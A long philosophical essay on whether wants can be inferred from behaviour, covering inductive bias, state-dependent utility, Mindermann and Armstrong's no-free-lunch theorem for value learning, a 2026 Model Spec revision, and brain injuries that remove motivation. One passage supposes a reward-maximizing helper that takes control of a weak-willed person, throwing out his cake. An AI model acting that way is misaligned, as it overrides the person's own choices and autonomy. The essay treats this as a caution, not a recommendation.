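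Her weights are an assumption too, but a weaker form of the theorem needs no weights. Whatever she predicts, there is a possible pair of berries that would make her wrong about both. Every way of learning fails in some possible world, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that decide how it generalises from the cases it has seen to those it hasn't. The walker's bias is the assumption that berries that look alike taste alike.

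### Is an inductive bias a value?

Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that the theorem makes values necessary for choosing between hypotheses, because without assumptions there is no reason to expect one hypothesis to be more accurate than another. Scientists who prefer simple hypotheses therefore can't defend the preference by saying that it leads to accurate ones, and moral or political values are natural candidates for justifying the choice instead. Johnson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Thomas Kuhn had listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the virtues of a good theory, and many philosophers took these to be purely epistemic. Johnson follows Helen Longino in doubting this. Kuhn's virtues include consistency with accepted theories, and where those theories have ignored women, preferring consistency helps to keep women ignored. Longino proposed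 novelty as a rival virtue.

Johnson's example of simplicity is the sleeping pill Ambien, which the American regulator approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson thinks the researchers' preference for a simple account carried a social value, because they treated the male body as the standard.

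Sterkenburg replies that an inductive bias can be an ordinary assumption about the subject matter. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. If she already believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic shape, she will conclude that other samples of the salt have it too. Her assumption may be false, but it is not a recommendation. He also describes a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, and that a digit remains the same digit when it moves slightly. They designed the network around these assumptions because they believed them to be true of handwriting.

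David Hume's problem of induction suggests that nothing justifies such assumptions, at least if a justification may not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Sterkenburg points out that this is no argument for values. If values could justify the assumptions, they would have solved Hume's problem, and nobody thinks they have. The walker may badly want the last two berries to be sweet, but her wish is no more evidence about them than the first dozen berries were under Wolpert's average.

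The Ambien case fits this reply quite well. The trials relied on the assumption that men and women clear the drug at the same speed. Researchers could learn from blood samples that this was false, without holding any view about fairness. Values may explain why it took twenty years to correct the dose, which is a good reason to ask whose bodies researchers take as standard. But values explain the error as a cause, the way hunger explains why the woman opened her fridge.

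Johnson's subtler argument, which this doesn't answer, is that whether an assumption works depends on the world, which people's values have helped to shape. A program built on the assumption that the future will resemble the past may predict correctly because an injustice continues. It would then be relying on values, but only as part of what it describes, just as Wentworth's forecaster has to know that voters think a tax is unfair. Whether a court or an employer ought to use the prediction is a separate question, and Johnson is surely right that we can't answer it with an accuracy figure.

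Both sides now pay more attention to how engineers build learning systems. Sterkenburg's *Values in machine learning* (2024) argued that the general argument from the limits of evidence does not show that learning algorithms must contain values. Its December 2025 revision still finds that argument too quick, but grants that designers can't avoid some judgements that are not about truth. LeCun's group, for instance, trained their network to reduce squared error. They could not use the obvious measure, the share of digits it misread, because their training method needed a penalty that changes smoothly. Nothing about handwriting required squared error in particular, but the group wanted a network they could train with the computers they had.

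That want helps to explain which network they built, but it gave them no grounds for thinking that a digit stays the same when it moves. Similarly, the walker's appetite gives her no grounds for thinking that similar berries taste alike. If someone asks why she thinks so, she can mention other fruit she has eaten. If they ask again, she will probably have to rely on the same assumption, and she may have nothing else to say in its defence. But it is still an assumption about fruit and, unlike a want, it could be shown to be false by one bite of the wrong berry.

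## What choices reveal about beliefs and wants, and the no-free-lunch theorem of value learning

One bite can show the walker that she was wrong about a berry. Someone watching her would find it harder to tell whether she likes berries, since she might be eating them from hunger, habit or politeness. The reader who objected to Wentworth relied on a theorem from value learning about this difficulty. The theorem concerns people who make mistakes, but choices can be ambiguous even when people make no mistakes.

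### Betting on rain

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that people's bets reveal how likely they think things are. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether a friend promises her £10 if it rains tomorrow or £10 if it stays dry. De Finetti would conclude that she thinks rain is 50% likely. That is right if £10 is worth the same to her in any weather. But suppose money is worth four times as much to her on a dry day, because she spends dry days in town and wet days at home. Then she would be indifferent between the bets only if she thought rain was 80% likely.

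The table multiplies the probability of each kind of weather by the size of the prize and by a weight for how much a pound is worth to her in that weather.

| Bet | Rain 0.5, dry 0.5; weights 1 and 1 | Rain 0.8, dry 0.2; weights 0.625 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win £10 if it rains | 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 = 5 |
| Win £10 if it is dry | 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Win £12 if it rains, lose £8 if it is dry | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

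The two descriptions agree on these bets and on every other bet about the weather, so nobody can tell from her betting which is true.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form of the trick. Let *p* be the probability of some state of the world in one description, *q* its probability in another, and *u* the utility of a prize. Then

*p* × *u* = *q* × (*p* ÷ *q*) × *u*.

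An observer can therefore replace *p* with any *q*, as long as neither is zero, and compensate by multiplying the prize's utility in that state by *p* ÷ *q*. The weights 0.625 and 2.5 are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 and 0.5 ÷ 0.2. Economists call a utility that varies with the state "state-dependent".

A theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954 rules this out only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He proved that, given this assumption, exactly one set of probabilities fits any preferences that meet the conditions. Baccelli points out that the conditions don't imply the assumption, since the woman's preferences meet all of them under either description.

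One could try to make the assumption true by describing outcomes more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone packing for an outing. A bathing suit is worth more to them at the beach than at a tennis court, so the outcome has to be described as "a bathing suit at the beach". In the same way, "£10 on a wet day" and "£10 on a dry day" would be different outcomes for the woman. But Savage also needs, for each outcome, an act that would produce it in every state, and no act could give her £10 on a wet day if the day is dry.

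Baccelli adapts an example from Schervish and colleagues (1990) in which the assumption looks harmless but still causes trouble. Suppose that tomorrow a pound will be worth either one euro or half a euro, and a trader is indifferent between winning a pound in the first case and winning a pound in the second. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks they are equally likely. But winning a pound in the second case is the same as winning half a euro. If a euro is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the second case is twice as likely as the first, which gives the first a probability of 1/3. So her beliefs seem to depend on which currency the observer uses.

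Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that doesn't need Savage's peculiar acts. It gives every proposition a probability and a utility, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) showed that a person's preferences don't determine the two uniquely, because both can be adjusted together without changing the preferences.

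For example, suppose one woman gives rain a probability of 0.5, with a utility of −1 for news of rain and 1 for news of a dry day. Another gives rain a probability of 0.25, with utilities of −3 and 1. If the same adjustment applies to all their other probabilities and utilities, the two women rank every possible piece of news in the same order, although only the second thinks rain is less likely than a dry day. *Probability is real and value is complex* represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its utility, so steeper arrows stand for more welcome news. Turning all the arrows slightly changes the probabilities and utilities but keeps the order of steepness the same.

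Most ways to separate somebody's beliefs from her wants require more than watching her choose between bets. The simplest is to ask her how likely she thinks rain is. James Joyce (1999) does something similar in theory, adding a basic "more likely than" relation to Jeffrey's preferences to make the probabilities unique. It also helps if the chooser can influence what happens. Suppose the woman is sure of £10 whatever the weather and has no other interest in the weather. She has a reason to pay for a smaller chance of rain if a pound is worth four times as much to her on a dry day, but not if it is worth the same in any weather. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't always necessary, because the problem is less severe for people who depart from expected utility in certain ways.

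A description that fits a person's choices may not be true of the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as a common objection to arguments that start from theorems like Savage's. Edward Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, also holds that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Two women could place all the same bets even though one is 80% confident of rain and expects to get wet, while the other is 50% confident and doesn't know what to expect.

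### Someone who eats cake every night

An observer of real people also has to allow for their mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person by means of three things:

- A **policy** is a complete list of what the person does in every situation.
- A **reward function** represents what the person wants. It gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
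- A **planner** turns a reward function into a policy, mistakes included.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with a person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what the person does. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person longer could not help.

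Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. For any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that produces π whatever reward function it is given, so *p*(*R*) = π. They call this proof trivial. Such a planner takes no account of what the person wants, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules it out.

Suppose a man eats cake every night although there is fruit on the table. Here are four accounts of him, with the reward he gets from each food. "Regret" is the reward from the best food a helper could have served him minus the reward from the food it did serve.

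| Account | Cake | Fruit | How he chooses | Best to serve | Regret if served cake | Regret if served fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cake-lover | 1 | −1 | Takes what he wants most | Cake | 0 | 2 |
| Perfect bungler who hates cake | −1 | 1 | Takes what he wants least | Fruit | 2 | 0 |
| Indifferent man with a habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes cake | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Weak-willed fruit-lover | 0.2 | 0.8 | Takes whatever is sweetest | Fruit | 0.6 | 0 |

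All four accounts predict cake every night. Serving cake is the best a helper can do for the cake-lover and the worst it can do for the bungler. If the helper tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is 1 for either of them, half of the worst possible. Everitt and colleagues (2017) proved a similar general result. Whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst that any behaviour could produce under any reward function.

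Watching what else the man does doesn't help much. If he locks the cake tin every morning, the obvious explanation is that he would rather eat fruit but is weak-willed, and uses the lock to keep himself from the cake. But he could also prefer cake and lock the tin because he enjoys locking things. If he says he would rather eat fruit, he may just enjoy saying so.

These explanations become absurd when we extend them to the man's whole life. The competent man now wants at every moment exactly what he does, so if he trips on the stairs or loses his keys, he must have wanted to. The bungler wants the opposite of everything he does, and the man of habit wants nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong call these three accounts "degenerate". Hardly anyone would believe them, but behaviour alone gives an observer no reason to reject them. To reject them, the observer needs what the two call a normative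 assumption, such as "people don't usually want to fall downstairs". This is an assumption about people's wants or rationality that no observation of behaviour can establish.

A helper that guesses wrong about what a person wants can do more harm than serving the wrong food. An appendix to the longer 2017 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers a helper that can also change how the person behaves. If the person isn't fully rational, a helper that aims only to maximize his reward function gains by taking control. If it believed that a man who eats cake prefers fruit but is weak-willed, it might throw out the cake or find a way to stop him reaching for it. If he loved cake all along, he would have lost both the cake and the ability to choose for himself.

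### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Researchers usually get round a no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this assumption doesn't rule out the account of a man who wants to trip on the stairs, even though that account seems needlessly complicated. They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

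Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the man's behaviour is a million bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces his behaviour. The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer, so they are among the simplest explanations there are. The pair for the man of habit adds a few bits to the million-bit program so that it produces the same behaviour whatever he wants. The pair for the man who wants everything he does adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the program produces and 0 to every other action.

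A second result is that if any planner and reward function, however sensible, fit the man's behaviour, so does the pair you get by reversing both. Under the reversed pair, he wants the opposite of what we thought and goes about it in the opposite way. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the description, so we can't use simplicity to tell what he wants from its exact reverse.

They also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how irrational the man is in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to contain many such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians have explained the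 same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a study by Slovic and Tversky (1974) some participants changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument.

These results depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. They therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like changing a sign take few symbols. The 2017 version shows that the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even when the measure of simplicity also counts how long a program takes to run, though for two of the pairs this requires an extra assumption.

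Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws. Physics also allows degenerate explanations, such as a universe that starts empty and has a single law listing everything that ever happens. Such an explanation need not be much longer than the true one, yet many people think a preference for simplicity would lead physicists to the true laws if they had enough data.

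Kokotajlo also pointed out that the true pair might come first in the search. The degenerate pairs contain a program for the man's behaviour, and the shortest such program may well be one that describes his real wants and his real planner and then runs one on the other. If so, and the true pair is a million bits long, the man of habit is a few bits longer. Someone who tried programs in order of length would then find the true pair before any of the degenerate ones. The true pair can be complicated and still come first, as long as nothing simpler produces the same behaviour. Kokotajlo didn't believe that this is how things are. He suspected that a good theory of the brain would not divide neatly into wants and a planner, but he thought the paper had not ruled this possibility out.

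One of Armstrong's answers was that physicists only have to predict events, which corresponds to learning the man's policy. Dividing that policy into wants and a planner is a further step, which can't be completed even with unlimited data. Kokotajlo replied that physicists need a similar division to work out what would have happened if things had started differently.

Another answer is that the true pair implies where the man goes wrong, which his behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Armstrong compared the pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures. Such a file has to be larger than one for only the first picture, unless the second is easy to get from the first. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, because on his hypothesis the true pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to get from a person's behaviour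 to their mistakes, but he saw the failure to find one as evidence against it.

Armstrong's best answer is that even if Kokotajlo is right, the reversed pair is practically as short as the true one. Kokotajlo objected that one can add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, so if this were a problem, a preference for simplicity would be useless everywhere. But in physics the change does no harm, because the theory still makes the same predictions. Here it can do harm, because someone who wants to help the man will use the reward function without the planner, and if its sign is wrong, will give him food he hates. It also isn't obvious which version is simpler, since engineers write some programs that seek the highest reward and others that seek the lowest cost, and neither kind is noticeably longer.

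So Kokotajlo is right that nobody has shown the true pair to be far from the simplest. But if the true pair is only a few bits simpler than the others, measuring simplicity in a different programming language could reverse the order. Few people would let a helper choose between cake and fruit on that basis.

### Looking inside

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is about behaviour, and an observer might learn more from a person's brain. The 2017 version illustrates this with a poker game. Alice has three kings and two tens, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or call and compare cards, and she calls.

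Alice may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she is trying to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he will. As in the bets on rain, different combinations of beliefs and wants lead to the same choice. But if Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. The first Alice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the second would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

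This works only if the labels in the code are accurate. A line called "chance of winning" could compute something else, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Still, the example shows that two people who act alike can differ internally in ways that seem to bear directly on what they want. The theorem doesn't rule out using such evidence.

### Charity and the intentional stance

People often agree about what somebody wants without examining how that person's brain works. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Philosophers had already tried to state such assumptions.

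Donald Davidson's version is the principle of charity. He imagined that you and a friend see a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts and differ only in the position of the smaller one. Your friend may have mistaken the boat, or may use "yawl" to mean what others call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is better. Davidson thought that interpreters have to assume that other people's beliefs are mostly true and fit together, because otherwise they could not work out what anybody meant. He later extended this method to wants, drawing on Jeffrey's decision theory. Kim's claim that nobody could ascribe beliefs without a concept of rationality comes from this view.

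The principle of charity rules out interpreting someone as a bungler whose every choice is a mistake. But an interpreter who only tried to find as few mistakes as possible would conclude that people want everything they do, even when they fall downstairs. Davidson also expected interpreters to find that other people want things the interpreters themselves consider worth wanting. This rules out a wish to fall downstairs, but cake and fruit both seem worth wanting, so charity doesn't settle whether someone who chooses cake prefers it or prefers fruit and is weak-willed.

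Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes Daniel Dennett's description of the "intentional stance", a method of prediction. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it *ought* to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. This is a sensible way to predict a Go program, even for someone who knows nothing about its code. The "ought" can be read as a statement about design, as when we say a clock "ought" to strike at noon, so it does not necessarily support the objection to Wentworth. If the predictions fail, we drop the assumption that the thing is rational.

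Armstrong contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take when they want to know what someone wants so that they can help. Being able to predict someone is not enough to know how to help them, since all four accounts of the man with the cake predict the same thing. Armstrong thinks that evolution gave people an "empathy machine" that does both jobs, so the humane account of a person feels like the simple one. A mind without this machinery might find that account very complicated. He writes that an AI could have all the world's video, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that the AI "would not be wrong".

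A reader called Veedrac objected that people have preferences as a matter of fact, so someone who thinks Veedrac would prefer a life of agony to a happy one is mistaken about the world. Veedrac compared reward functions to temperature scales. Someone could design a scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, but which of two things is hotter would still be a fact. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us, but he thought this mattered little to us, since we can use empathy and reflection to say what we prefer.

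Armstrong's position goes further than the theorem, which shows that behaviour doesn't determine a person's wants but leaves open that something else could. How pain feels to Veedrac is not part of Veedrac's policy, and the two versions of Alice differ in what goes on inside them. But Veedrac's comparison doesn't solve the observer's problem, because a thermometer is no help to someone who has to guess whether its numbers go up or down as things get hotter.

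### What an observer can recover with an assumption

Later research has mostly asked how much an observer can learn about a person's wants after assuming something about the planner. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", so that they choose better options more often but not always. Let *r* be the difference in reward between cake and fruit, and let *n* measure how noisy the man's choices are. In the usual model, the odds that he chooses cake are

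P(cake) ÷ P(fruit) = e^(*r* ÷ *n*).

Suppose he now eats cake on 73 nights out of 100 and fruit on the other 27. The odds are about 2.7, so *r* ÷ *n* is about 1. If *n* is 1, he prefers cake by 1 point; if *n* is 2, by 2 points. If he is a noisy bungler, who usually takes what he wants least, he prefers fruit. The observer can now infer a preference from the data, but its direction and size depend on which of these assumptions the observer makes.

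Under this assumption, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their whole reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their preferences. But the assumption may be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors do harm. An error about the amount of noise is fairly harmless. In the example, it changed how strongly the man prefers cake but not which food he prefers. An error about how much people discount the future can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. In a second paper (2024), Skalse and Abate found that even very small errors about the planner can produce large errors about the reward function.

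The weak-willed fruit-lover remains a hard case. Psychologists often describe people like him as discounting the future hyperbolically, which roughly means that a pleasure becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close. In the morning he would choose fruit for the evening, but in the evening he chooses cake. Skalse and Abate showed in another paper that such people's behaviour generally isn't enough to determine what would be best for them.

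One could also try to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated people who had various biases. They found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it. They recommended a compromise between learning people's biases and assuming them.

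In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an assumption of its own when it revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences.

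If the man with the cake asks a model to order his usual cake, the assumption favours reading him as a cake-lover, and that will usually be right. But he may have told the model last week that he wanted help eating less cake. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for this, and the model then has to judge which message better reflects what he values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

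Two ideas seem to support OpenAI's policy. The first is a claim about people, that what they ask for is usually a good guide to what they value. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that people's behaviour alone could not establish this. The second is a moral view. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it values human autonomy and doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. Someone could hold this moral view even if instructions were a rather poor guide to what people value.

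### What follows for the person doing the thinking

Wentworth's reader took the theorem as support for the claim that nobody can think without some kind of "should". The theorem does show that nobody can infer a person's wants from their behaviour without an assumption that the behaviour doesn't supply. Mindermann and Armstrong describe this as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the reward function as the "ought". But "he wants cake" is not a claim about what he ought to do. A normative assumption such as "people don't usually want to fall downstairs" isn't one either, and somebody could believe it without approving of anything.

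One bite could refute the walker's assumption that similar berries taste alike, but no behaviour could refute the assumption about stairs. If Armstrong is right that there is no further fact about what people want, then we need a purpose, such as helping the man with the cake, to choose between accounts of what he wants. Instrumentalists would then have a real example of beliefs that rest on what somebody wants to achieve. But the example would cover only beliefs about wants, and if Veedrac is right, it doesn't cover those either.

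The theorem doesn't imply the same about the man's other beliefs. When he looks in the tin and sees one slice left, he isn't inferring a reward function from a policy. The observer in the theorem is also a poor example of a mind that needs norms, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it knows how the world works and everything the man will do, and lacks only an account of his wants. Assuming this doesn't prove that a mind could know so much without norms, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it couldn't.

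The theorem bears more on the sentence "I want X", where Wentworth's chain of reasons ended. Someone who asks what they really want is partly in the observer's position, like the people who confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The man can't tell from his record of eating cake whether he loves it or is weak-willed. He has other evidence, such as his disappointment after the last bite or his relief when the tin is empty. But he has to assume that the relief reveals what he wants and isn't just another weakness. He can be much surer that there is one slice left than that he wants it, which is awkward for anyone who thinks his belief about the slice rests on his belief about what he wants.

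The bets on rain are a closer analogy for the objection because they involve a belief about the weather. An observer can't tell from the woman's bets whether she is 50% or 80% confident of rain. But the woman can still check whether she ought to be as confident as she is, in the sense of "ought" that Wentworth would accept, by recording whether it rains the day after each of a hundred evenings like this one. If it rains after about fifty of them, 80% was a poor forecast, however little a pound is worth to her in the rain.

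## Does thinking stop when wanting stops?

Wentworth's reader believed that people who got rid of their motives would have to stop thinking. Nobody could ethically test this by removing someone's motives, but some brain injuries come close to doing so.

### Waiting for a light

The French neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described a condition they called auto-activation deficit, in which patients do almost nothing when they are alone. They sit in a chair or lie in bed all day, though they are neither paralysed nor drowsy, and they answer questions sensibly. Bernard Baars retells some of their cases in *Empty mind* (2002). One man put a cigarette between his lips and then lay there for half an hour without lighting it. He explained, when someone asked, that he was waiting for a light. Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin until his son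 told him to move. An active businessman became inert after a wasp sting led to brain damage. His condition surprised him but didn't bore him, and with some stimulation he could still play bridge at a high level.

The damage is usually to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These are clusters of cells deep in the brain that form circuits with the frontal cortex. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) distinguish people with this condition, auto-activation deficit, from apathetic people who have trouble working out a plan. People with auto-activation deficit can't start thoughts or actions by themselves, but they are relatively good at doing what others ask. In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib (2004) treats motivation as a separate function between emotion and action.

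The businessman's case partly supports Wentworth's reader, because it is evidence that wants drive belief. Patients like him often say that their minds are "a total blank" when nobody is talking to them, so whatever the injury removed seems to start much ordinary thought. But his case is no evidence that wants justify belief. If he concludes from the bidding during a game that the player on his left holds the king of spades, the bidding supports this conclusion exactly as well as it would have before the wasp stung him.

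An invitation to play bridge seems to supply a want. Nobody plays well without trying to win tricks, and perhaps the other players revived that want in the patient for an hour. If so, the patients don't show that anyone can reason with no wants at all.

The patients may not even have lost their wants. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) describes an experiment in which thirteen of them squeezed a handle. When the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, they did about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. When a harder squeeze won more of the money on offer, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones, although their skin responded to the money much as the other group's did. The injury seems to have cut a connection between valuing something and acting to get it.

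### The test scores of a kitchen worker

Anecdotes about such patients playing bridge don't establish how well they reason. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes three years of follow-up with one patient, LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker who had spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke, he didn't speak or start any activity without stimulation, and when doctors questioned him, he said his mind was completely empty. Three years later he was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between months 15 and 36.

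His scores on tests of thinking changed much less. The table gives some of them, with the typical score and its usual spread.

| Test | Typical score | Month 15 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about visual patterns | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Repeating digits in order | 6 ± 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Words recalled after a delay, without hints | 14 ± 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Words recalled after a delay, with or without hints | 15 ± 1 | 14 | 14 |
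| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Sorting rules found in a card test | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |

At month 15 LD still had little drive, yet he reasoned about visual patterns as well as the average person. He recalled only 5 words unaided that month, but 14 with hints. By the later tests his drive had returned, but his unaided recall was slightly worse. This counts against the explanation that at month 15 he had the memories and lacked the impulse to search for them. He did get better at finding words for a given letter. More drive may have helped, since that test requires people to keep producing answers without further prompting.

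LD is not a clean case of reasoning without motivation, because lack of oxygen had damaged much of his brain and he had serious trouble with planning and flexible thinking throughout. Riveros and colleagues mention two patients with more limited damage to the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia. The one with damage to the lower part lost drive but could still plan, while the one with damage to the upper part lost the ability to plan but kept drive. These cases suggest that drive and planning depend on different circuits, though very few such patients are on record.

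The empty mind is hard to verify. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) defines it as an absence of self-reported thoughts, and only some patients report an empty mind. But a patient who starts nothing may not start reporting thoughts either, and "what are you thinking about?" is the kind of prompt that rouses these patients. The man with the cigarette may already have been waiting for a light, or he may have thought of that explanation when someone asked, like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers also woke thirteen patients from the stage of sleep in which most vivid dreams occur. Four reported dreams, which were short and unemotional. A dream is weak evidence of reasoning, but these dreams arose without anyone prompting them.

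### Keeping warm by expecting to be warm

The patients' cases suggest that wanting and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain, but a prominent theory, predictive processing, implies that wants and beliefs are the same kind of thing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and the body, and works to reduce the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual signals. It can either revise a prediction or move the body so that the signals change. Researchers call the second process active inference. Which of the two happens depends largely on "precision", the weight a prediction or signal carries.

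Suppose a woman walks into a room that she expected to be at 20 °C, and her skin's signals indicate 14 °C. If her prediction has a precision of 1 and the signals have a precision of 5, her new estimate is the weighted average:

(1 × 20 + 5 × 14) ÷ 6 = 15.

She now believes that the room is cold. Her brain also predicts that her body is at 37 °C, but gives this prediction a precision of 99. If signals with a precision of 1 indicate 36 °C, then

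(99 × 37 + 1 × 36) ÷ 100 = 36.99.

This prediction has hardly changed, so most of the error remains until she shivers and puts on a coat, which brings the signals back up to 37 °C. According to the theory, her desire for warmth is this persistent prediction of being warm.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, accept that on this account there is "no essential difference" between goals and predictions. Direction of fit is then a matter of degree and can change. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may work hard to make that true, but after enough bad results she may revise her opinion of herself instead, turning the goal into an ordinary belief. In a hunger striker, expectations that come from commitment to a cause temporarily outweigh the body's prediction of food.

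### Have the wants gone, or only the word?

If brains only reduce prediction error, it is puzzling that people don't sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. *Controlled Optimism* argues that people make optimistic predictions, for example that they will have enough to eat. In a dark room, these predictions become more and more false, until the person leaves to make them true.

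In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone think this reply brings desires back. They imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the room, so that every bodily prediction comes true, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. One could add more predictions, about seeing friends or going for walks. But an ascetic may predict a day of solitary meditation, which is optimistic for her only because she wants such a day.

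They also point out that people try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash. If predictions worked by making themselves true, this one ought to make her drink too much. Defenders could answer that the prediction of overdrinking has low precision, or that she really predicts she will either drink too much or stop herself. The first answer helps only if the precision can be established without looking at what she does, and the second seems strained.

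Colin Klein (2020, in *Predictive Processing*) describes the theory's toolkit as containing "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" and argues that correcting errors can be too slow. A person who opens their front door and sees an elephant has to revise their picture of their living room. If the brain learns only that its guess was wrong, it may need many more guesses, like a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another. If the error signal is rich enough to describe the elephant, the brain might as well have sent the description. In an earlier paper, *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein notes the odd implication that if people perceive whatever their brains predict, then people who act on a prediction of their goal must be hallucinating that they have already reached it.

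In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum recount another of his arguments, about changing one's mind. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, or a thirsty person could conclude that she doesn't drink when thirsty. Yet she has to drop it at once if she learns that the water is contaminated. The brain could store an exception, but it would need one for every possible danger. Someone with separate beliefs and wants only has to stop wanting that water. Andy Clark, in the same account, replies that a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. He argues that a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way, and that its precision determines how strongly it moves one to act.

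Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have overlooked a change in the theory. In versions developed since 2015, an agent compares plans by how much uncertainty each would remove and how close each would bring it to its "preferred outcomes", which it stores separately from its model of the world. For example, an agent that prefers seeing red and explores a place where everything is blue will learn to expect blue but still prefer red. In their view, such an agent has desires, even if the theory doesn't call them that.

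One research group tried to avoid this by having an agent learn its preferences the same way it learns facts, from what it encounters most often. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor to an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that they like spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of their life. In the group's simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can be simple or it can explain all of action, but not both, and the evidence so far seems to support them.

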